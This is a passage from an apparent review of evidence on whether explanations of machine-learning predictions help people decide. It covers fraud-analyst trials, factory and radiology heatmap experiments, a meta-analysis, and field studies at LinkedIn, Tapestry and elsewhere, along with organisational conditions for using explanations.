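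The researchers calculated several common quality metrics: deletion and insertion scores, stability under small changes, and sparsity, which is high when a few features get most of the credit. None was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and people were less confident when explanations were sparser. The baseline of zeros did best on the deletion test, yet participants found it the most confusing. This is a good reason not to use such metrics as a substitute for asking people, but a weaker criticism of the metrics themselves, which measure whether an explanation matches the model. An explanation of a strange model may be both faithful and confusing, and a metric that predicted confidence would be of little use if confidence is unrelated to being right.

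Only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts. About two thirds already knew about Shapley values, but for every dataset, most reported no knowledge of the subject. The study is therefore mainly evidence about how technically minded people judge unfamiliar cases.

Five of the seven authors work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software and has little obvious reason to play down explanations. This makes the null result more believable. But the three trials don't independently confirm each other, because Sérgio Jesus and Pedro Bizarro of Feedzai co-authored all of them and the first two used the same analysts and retailer.

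### Whether higher confidence means over-reliance

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that explanations create a severe risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. They infer this because people's confidence rose but their accuracy didn't. They don't report how often people followed wrong predictions with and without an explanation, which would measure the bias more directly.

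The gap has other possible causes. Participants rated confidence in their own decisions, so someone who overrules the model may also feel surer after reading an explanation. Participants may have been too cautious before they read the explanations. If people are right on 85 per cent of cases but strongly confident in only 40 per cent, some extra confidence is justified.

Unchanged accuracy also doesn't show that explanations are harmless, since following more wrong predictions can cancel out the benefit of following more right ones. The study found that people were much less accurate on cases where the model's prediction was further from the truth. They may have been copying its mistakes, or those cases may have been hard for people as well as the model. The finding combines all the conditions, so it doesn't show what effect the explanations had.

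The evidence therefore shows a risk of over-reliance rather than over-reliance itself. The researchers published their review records, including the models' predictions and the participants' decisions, so someone could count how often people followed wrong predictions in each condition. The risk is plausible. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that a convincing but poor explanation can give people an illusion of understanding and lead them to accept a bad output. Bansal and colleagues measured something close to this directly, though with highlighted text and lay participants.

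Higher confidence can cause practical problems even if reliance doesn't change. A confident loan officer may ask for fewer documents or consult colleagues less often. But in the second fraud trial, analysts who felt surer with explanations did not escalate significantly fewer cases.

### Experiments in which explanations helped

The best evidence in favour of explanations comes from image inspection. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with professionals. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland each checked 200 images of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 US radiologists each looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. In both experiments, everyone saw an AI model's score from 0 to 100, and half the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the suspicious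 areas.

| | Factory: score only | Factory: with heatmap | Radiology: score only | Radiology: with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Correct predictions followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong predictions overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of faulty items and the share of faultless items that people judge correctly, so approving everything can't inflate it. The gains of 7.7 and 4.7 points were both statistically significant, and heatmaps did not slow people down. Nearly three quarters of the factory workers with heatmaps did better than the model alone.

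Heatmaps affected reliance differently in the two experiments. Factory workers followed more of the correct predictions and overruled more of the wrong ones, which is what an explanation should achieve. Radiologists followed more of the correct predictions but also more of the wrong ones. They still got more answers right overall, because the model was right on 45 of the 50 X-rays. On average, each radiologist gained over four correct answers by following about 10 per cent more of the correct predictions, and lost about a third of an answer by following more of the five wrong ones.

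Both experiments provide little evidence on over-reliance. The factory model's reported accuracy implies that it, too, was wrong on only five images. Five different mistakes might have produced a different result, regardless of how many people reviewed them.

The researchers also didn't tell participants how accurate the model was. Those who saw only a score had to work out for themselves how far to trust it, and they often overruled it when it was right. Telling people the model's record might have produced some of the heatmaps' benefit. Even so, the tasks were real, the staff were experienced, and the effects were large enough to matter to an employer. The results show that explanations can improve decisions, but not that SHAP charts do. Senoner and colleagues say that tables of data need separate tests.

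### What separates gains from null results

Adding an explanation to a prediction improves people's decisions very little on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 33 studies from 27 articles, measuring effects in standard deviations, the usual spread of accuracy between people. People given a prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, but only 0.09 better than people given the prediction alone (95 per cent interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, those effects are about 5 points and 1 point. A study without a prediction-only group would report the larger figure, which includes the benefit of the prediction itself.

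Even the smaller effect may be an overestimate. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. Leaving out the high-risk studies reduced the overall effect to 0.07, with an interval that just includes zero. Haag excluded trials in which the same people worked under several conditions, as they did in all three Feedzai trials, so the meta-analysis provides largely separate evidence for the same conclusion.

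Changing the type of explanation doesn't seem to help. Feature attribution had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactual explanations −0.02, but these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Haag suggests that the fit between an explanation and the task matters more than its type, although the meta-analysis didn't test this.

Explanations seem to help more when they give people information they lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments on text. Explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive writing, but did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because they added hardly any useful information to what those people already had. A heatmap can direct a factory worker to a missing component that is easy to overlook. But a fraud analyst who sees that the delivery address raised the risk already has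 the address on the screen, and Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that their model was using the same signals as the analysts.

It also helps if people can check what the explanation points to. A worker can inspect the highlighted part of a circuit board for a defect, but no one can tell from a +0.12 for account age whether the account is fraudulent.

The third factor is how readily people follow the model to begin with. An explanation that simply persuades them to follow it will raise accuracy if the model is more accurate than they are and they overrule it too often, but it will do harm if they already follow the model too readily. Feedback may change this over time, and *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) argues for paying more attention to how people learn. But fraud analysts and loan officers often find out whether they were right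 only weeks or years later, if at all.

These factors come from comparing experiments that also differed in many other ways, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than as rules. A company considering SHAP charts for its reviewers could add a fourth condition to its trial, in which reviewers see the prediction, the model's confidence and how often similar predictions have been right. If reviewers do as well with this information as with the charts, the company can help them more cheaply.

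## Bringing explanations into daily work at companies

Reviewers in a trial look at an explanation because researchers put it on the screen, but at work they can ignore it or never open the tool that shows it. LinkedIn and the fashion group Tapestry have run field experiments on what employees do with a model's advice in their jobs. LinkedIn gave its sales staff scores with written reasons, while Tapestry compared an interpretable model with an opaque one.

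### From attribution scores to sentences at LinkedIn

LinkedIn's account directors each look after between five and more than sixty companies that pay for its hiring and learning products, renewing their contracts and trying to sell them more. They used to rely on scattered dashboards and intuition to judge which customers might grow or leave. *Unlocking Sales Growth* (Jena, Yang and Tan, 2023) describes Account Prioritizer, the system LinkedIn built to help them. It uses boosted trees trained on two years of sales to predict how much each customer's spending will change, and ranks customers by that prediction. In a focus group, salespeople said they needed the reasons behind a score before they could act on it, and wanted to check those reasons against what they knew.

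LinkedIn's CrystalCandle tool explains a model's predictions in written text. *CrystalCandle* (Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad, 2021) describes how the tool works with a model that predicts which customers will buy more job advertisements. An attribution method such as SHAP or LIME first scores the features for one customer. The highest-scoring features might be listed as "paid_job_s4: 0.030" and "job_view_s4: 0.013", which means nothing to a salesperson. To turn these scores into text, the data scientists sort the features by hand into four layers.

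| Layer | Example | What the tool does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Original feature | Views per job two months ago; views per job last month | Takes the numbers for the sentence |
| Super-feature | Views per job | Writes one sentence |
| Ultra-feature | Job views, which covers both views and viewers per job | Keeps only the highest-ranked sentence |
| Category | Product performance | Joins related sentences into a paragraph |

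Each super-feature has a template. For views per job, the tool fills in both months' figures, calculates the change and produces "Views per job changed from 200 to 300 (+50%) in the last month." It gives the sentence the highest attribution score among its features, here 0.013. If the sentence about viewers per job scored 0.010, the tool would drop it as a near-duplicate. The remaining sentences go to the software salespeople use to manage their accounts. A column shows each customer's score, and hovering over a small "i" opens the reasons.

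The first version had only the bottom two layers. LinkedIn added the others after the tool's users asked for less repetition and better-organised text. Templates take work to write, but LinkedIn could reuse more than 80 per cent of its job advertisement templates for a second product, which more than halved the preparation time.

A sentence produced this way can mislead even if every number in it is correct. A SHAP score compares last month's views with the background data, but the sentence compares them with the month before. Suppose the average customer gets 100 views per job and this customer's fell from 310 to 300. That high number could still be a leading reason to expect growth, yet the salesperson would read that views had fallen by 3 per cent. The template also doesn't show whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction. LinkedIn's tool has optional thresholds and weights for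 its sentences, which might filter out some of these cases, but it would be safer to print the average next to the customer's figure.

Soon after the launch, salespeople also found some of the sentences confusing. One described a change in the "distinct countries of job posts", and they couldn't tell whether this meant the countries where viewers lived or where the customer was recruiting. The data scientists went through the sentences with them in several working sessions and rewrote the unclear ones.

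### What LinkedIn's trials measured

Yang and colleagues tested alerts with written reasons in two three-month trials. Each salesperson got alerts for only a random share of their accounts. For job advertisements, 17.0 per cent of sales opportunities led to an upsell with alerts and 14.0 per cent without (p = 0.084). For recruiting software, the figures were 9.6 and 5.9 per cent (p = 0.214), in a trial that coincided with the pandemic's hiring freezes. Neither difference is significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

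The job-advertisement trial also found that average spending per account doubled, from $32,626 to $65,733, which is hard to believe when the upsell rate rose by only a fifth. The reported p-value of 0.074 is also inconsistent with the reported standard errors, which would make the result highly significant in an ordinary test.

Account Prioritizer had a larger trial. Salespeople saw scores and reasons for a random half of their accounts and neither for the other half, with the halves balanced by account size, sales segment and region. LinkedIn chose this design because giving the tool to only some salespeople might have affected their pay. There were about 4,500 accounts in each group, and the trial lasted six months. Jena and colleagues measured

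$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n_T}\sum_{j\in T}\frac{\text{bookings}_j}{\text{target}_j}-\frac{1}{n_C}\sum_{j\in C}\frac{\text{bookings}_j}{\text{target}_j},$$

where $T$ is the group of accounts with scores, $C$ is the control group, and $n_T$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of accounts in each. They report that this measure of renewal growth was 8.08 per cent higher with scores and reasons.

The random assignment makes this the best evidence that such a system can be worth having. But the control group had neither scores nor reasons, so the whole gain could have come from the ranking rather than the reasons. Reform Austin, a news site, carried a story presenting the 8 per cent as LinkedIn's proof that explainable AI has practical value, a stronger claim than the trial supports.

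Adding a group that received scores without reasons might not have shown whether the reasons helped. If reasons account for about a sixth of the total benefit, as explanations did in Haag's meta-analysis, detecting their effect would take about 36 times as many accounts as detecting the total benefit with the same confidence. LinkedIn may not have that many customers.

There are other reasons to be careful with the 8.08 per cent:

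- Jena and colleagues give no margin of error. They also call the figure a percentage lift, although their formula produces a difference between two ratios. The two are nearly the same if the control accounts renewed at close to their targets.
- The formula counts every account equally. If a $10,000 account renews at $15,000 and a $1 million account renews at $900,000, the average ratio is 1.2, although total bookings are 9 per cent below target. An 8 per cent rise in the average therefore needn't mean 8 per cent more revenue.
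- Salespeople may have moved their time from accounts without scores to accounts with them. If that raised one group from 100 to 104 per cent of target and lowered the other to 96.2, the measured lift would be about 8 per cent with almost no overall gain.
- The result covers only salespeople who opened the tool at least once. The comparison is still fair, because each of them had accounts in both groups, but it doesn't apply to people who never looked.

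### Adoption and frequent use

LinkedIn reports that 85 per cent of its salespeople adopted Account Prioritizer, but it counted anyone who had ever viewed the scores, even once. Everyday use looks lower in the 2021 study, where salespeople clicked on 2.3 per cent of the displayed alerts with written reasons in one line of business and 5.9 per cent in another. Both rates were higher than for the older rule-based alerts (1.7 and 2.4 per cent), but the new alerts also came from a different system for choosing accounts, so the written reasons may not explain the difference.

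Jena and colleagues then asked whether using the scores more often would bring further gains. They compared 280 salespeople who went from infrequent use of the tool (in one to three months of a year) to consistent use (in four or more) with 596 who remained infrequent users. Renewal growth was 20.4 per cent higher among the consistent users.

Nobody assigned these salespeople to use the tool more often, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The team matched them on account size, region, sales segment, time in the job and several other characteristics, and found no significant difference in renewal growth in the six months beforehand. These are sensible precautions, but matching can't account for traits LinkedIn didn't record, such as ambition, which may lead a salesperson both to open more tools and to sell more. Success may also lead salespeople to use the tool more, since someone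 with several promising renewals has more reason to look at the scores.

The 20.4 per cent is therefore weak evidence that frequent use raises sales, and even weaker evidence that the written reasons do, because both groups could read them. LinkedIn could have run another randomised experiment, although Jena and colleagues thought this was impossible because everyone already had the scores. The company was running activities to encourage use at the time, so it could have sent the reminders or training to a random half of infrequent users and compared the sales of everyone in the two halves, whether or not they responded.

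### A readable model that allocators overruled at Tapestry

Explanations can also lead people to reject advice they should have taken. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a large fashion company, described in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, an article for MIT's business school. Its allocators decide how many of each product to send to each shop. A shop runs out if they send too few, while sending too many leaves less stock for shops where it would sell.

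For half of the decisions, allocators got a recommendation from a readable model, a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendation came from a machine-learning model they couldn't read, which used sixteen weeks of sales, along with promotions and holidays. Allocators could overrule either model.

Allocators accepted the opaque model's recommendations more often than the readable model's, and they made better decisions with it. When they used the readable model, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. The two models performed similarly, so DeStefano and colleagues attribute the worse results to allocators overruling the readable model more often. The researchers found this pattern when allocators felt very uncertain about demand.

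To find out why, the researchers held 31 interviews with 14 employees: ten decision-makers, two managers and two developers. They propose two explanations.

**Overconfident troubleshooting** occurs when people reject a recommendation because they think they understand the process behind it better than they do. Suppose a shop sold 10, 14 and 30 bags in the last three weeks, and a model weights those weeks 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to forecast sales of 21.2 bags. An allocator can see that the 30 accounts for most of the forecast, decide that a group of tourists must have bought those bags, and send only 12. The allocator may be right about the tourists but has no evidence. With an opaque model, the allocator could not trace the forecast to a number that seems wrong.

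**Social proof** is the tendency to follow other people in an uncertain situation. Allocators knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model. They couldn't check its reasoning, so they relied on their colleagues' judgement of it.

The interviews make both explanations plausible, but the experiment didn't test them separately. The models differed in method, data and readability, and allocators had another reason to accept the opaque one because their colleagues had worked on it. Some allocators may have overruled the three-week average simply because it didn't account for an approaching holiday. To separate these influences, a company would have to show allocators the same recommendations with and without the reasoning, and tell only some of them about their colleagues' involvement.

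The experiment also provides little direct evidence about SHAP charts, since neither model came with one. The readable model could be inspected in full, whereas a chart only partly explains an opaque model. A chart might still prompt the same behaviour, because it names features that a reader can build a story around, as one of Kaur and colleagues' respondents did.

A field experiment at a drinks vending machine business supports the idea that involvement matters. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* found that workers were generally reluctant to follow an algorithm's advice on which products to stock, but became more willing once it incorporated their own forecasts. Using their forecasts gives workers some influence over the recommendation, which explaining a finished model doesn't. But acceptance is only useful if the advice is good, and a company could use respected colleagues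 to promote a bad model just as effectively as a good one.

### Why professionals choose not to consult a tool

In *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?*, Yu and Talwalkar (2025) studied an earlier step, whether people choose to consult a tool regularly. They interviewed 16 people in the United States between October 2023 and October 2024. Six worked in medicine, four in journalism, four in public health and welfare, and two in law. Five of the 16 were mainly researchers who had worked closely with practitioners.

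In the interviews, four things appeared to influence whether people use a model's advice: their own experience, their view of the model, the consequences for them, and the expected effects on their employer and the people they serve. Better explanations would mainly change their view of the model. A doctor who stays legally responsible for a patient may not want a model's advice however clearly it is presented, and one medical interviewee objected to being told what to do by a system when they would still be liable. Several interviewees also said poor integration with existing work was a serious barrier, especially where staff are already close to burnout.

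Even where people wanted reasons, a list of features might not have been enough. One lawyer said the defence could once question a probation officer who thought a defendant likely to reoffend, but now it gets a risk score. The lawyer asked, "what am I supposed to do with that score?" A doctor made a similar point about advice delivered all at once, because doctors are used to discussing difficult cases with colleagues and asking follow-up questions. Some interviewees preferred chatbots for this reason, but a chatbot's answer about a separate risk model can be wrong in the same ways as the language-model narratives described earlier.

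People were more comfortable with outputs they could check. One interviewee in public health was happy to ask an AI tool for a spreadsheet formula, because a wrong formula obviously fails. Doctors were more sceptical of tools that search and summarise patients' records, partly because they doubted the tools' accuracy and already had established alternatives.

Sixteen interviews can identify reasons but can't show how common each one is. Everyone interviewed had some experience with AI tools, and many of the uses they discussed involved generating text or searching documents rather than making predictions from tables. Their opinions of what the models could do are at least two years old. Liability and lack of time are less likely to have changed as the models improved.

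### Analysts who explain alerts to technicians

*Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a pump manufacturer where people answer follow-up questions. Its customer service team monitors pumps at customers' sites through sensors. Simple rules raise an alert when a reading crosses a known threshold. A machine-learning system also looks for unusual patterns that no rule covers, but these may be harmless.

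When the system reports an anomaly, a data analyst explains to the service technicians which combination of readings triggered it. The technicians, sometimes with the engineers who develop the pumps, judge whether it indicates a fault or a rare but normal event, and protect the customer's pump if necessary. Once the team understands the pattern, it can add a rule to the simpler software, which can display the rule with each alert so that technicians don't need an analyst to explain it. The analysts also meet the software's developers every week, so what the technicians learn reaches people who can change the system.

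When a team turns an alert into a rule, the rule may produce many false alarms if it is based on one incident. The team can check the proposed rule against past readings before adopting it. Operators at a German car plant, Herrmann's other case, suggested a similar check for changes to their maintenance warnings. A group would test each trial change on earlier cases before making it permanent.

During testing at the car plant, many warnings had no real cause, and an operator had to inspect the machine each time. An explanation saves time here only if it lets the operator dismiss a warning without walking to the machine. Managers and operators also disagreed about who should be allowed to adjust the system. Managers considered restricting this to a few key users because they worried that operators might alter the warnings to avoid maintenance work. Operators thought these key users would know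 too little about individual machines.

Herrmann's evidence from the car plant consists of company documents and four interviews, and the project was still being set up. Some of the arrangements in the chapter are options that people discussed, not established routines. The chapter is a useful description of the work that explanations require, but it doesn't measure whether either company had fewer breakdowns or lower costs, so it doesn't show that the work saves more money than it costs.

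### Time, authority, feedback and interpretation

These studies suggest four conditions a company should meet before giving explanations to staff. None of the experiments varied the conditions one at a time, so the table lists them as things to check, each with a sign that it may be missing.

| Condition | What the company provides | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes for reading and checking reasons, included in workload targets | Staff stop opening explanations on busy days |
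| Authority to override | Clear limits on who may depart from the model, and how | Staff privately doubt many predictions but almost never overrule one |
| Feedback to the model's owners | A named person who must answer each report | The same wrong reason still appears months after someone reported it |
| Someone who interprets | An analyst or trained colleague whom staff can ask | Colleagues give conflicting accounts of the same chart |

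SHAP added 16 seconds to each review in the second fraud trial, which would mean another 53 minutes of work a day for an analyst who reviews 200 cases. A company can reduce the added time by showing explanations only on request, as LinkedIn does, or only for cases where they might change the decision. If it does neither and leaves the daily target unchanged, staff will have to skip the explanations or rush the cases.

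Authority to override the model is harder to get right. Tapestry's allocators had it and used it badly. A company should record each override with a short reason and later compare the results. A simple comparison isn't fair, since people overrule the model on unusual cases. For low-stakes decisions such as stock allocation, but not for medical treatment, the company could apply the model's recommendation to a few randomly chosen overruled cases and compare the results with those of the overrides. Other departments also need to see overrides. In Herrmann's example, a service team has to understand why an operator cancelled an alarm.

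Showing people their own results may help them use this authority well. Zara's store managers often departed from a pricing tool's recommendations during clearance sales, and most did so more when they had many prices to check. According to the business school IESE, Zara then gave managers feedback on the revenue they had achieved and made it easier to interpret. Those who had overruled the tool most began to follow it more. The feedback showed managers the consequences of their decisions rather than the model's reasoning. This approach suits jobs where results arrive within weeks.

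Incentives can also lead people to avoid explanations. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) reports an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as loan officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000. They often chose not to learn why an AI system rated one borrower riskier than another, although the explanation could have revealed that race or gender affected the rating. A lender that pays its officers only for volume or profit shouldn't expect optional explanations to expose discrimination. Someone with no stake in the loans should read a sample of the explanations.

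Feedback is only useful if it reaches someone who can fix the problem. An unclear sentence should go to whoever maintains the templates, a wrong customer record to the data team, and a feature with an implausible effect to the model's developer. Salespeople may see all three as "a bad reason", so they need a single place to report them and someone to sort the reports. If the company bought the model, the contract should state who at the supplier will respond and how quickly.

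The number of cases limits how much a company can rely on people to interpret explanations. By the end of 2020, LinkedIn's written recommendations covered more than three million accounts and over five thousand salespeople, so analysts couldn't have explained each one in person. The pump manufacturer's analysts can discuss individual alerts, where a mistake may damage expensive equipment. A lender could combine these approaches by using templates for routine applications and having an analyst available when a loan officer disagrees with the model's prediction.
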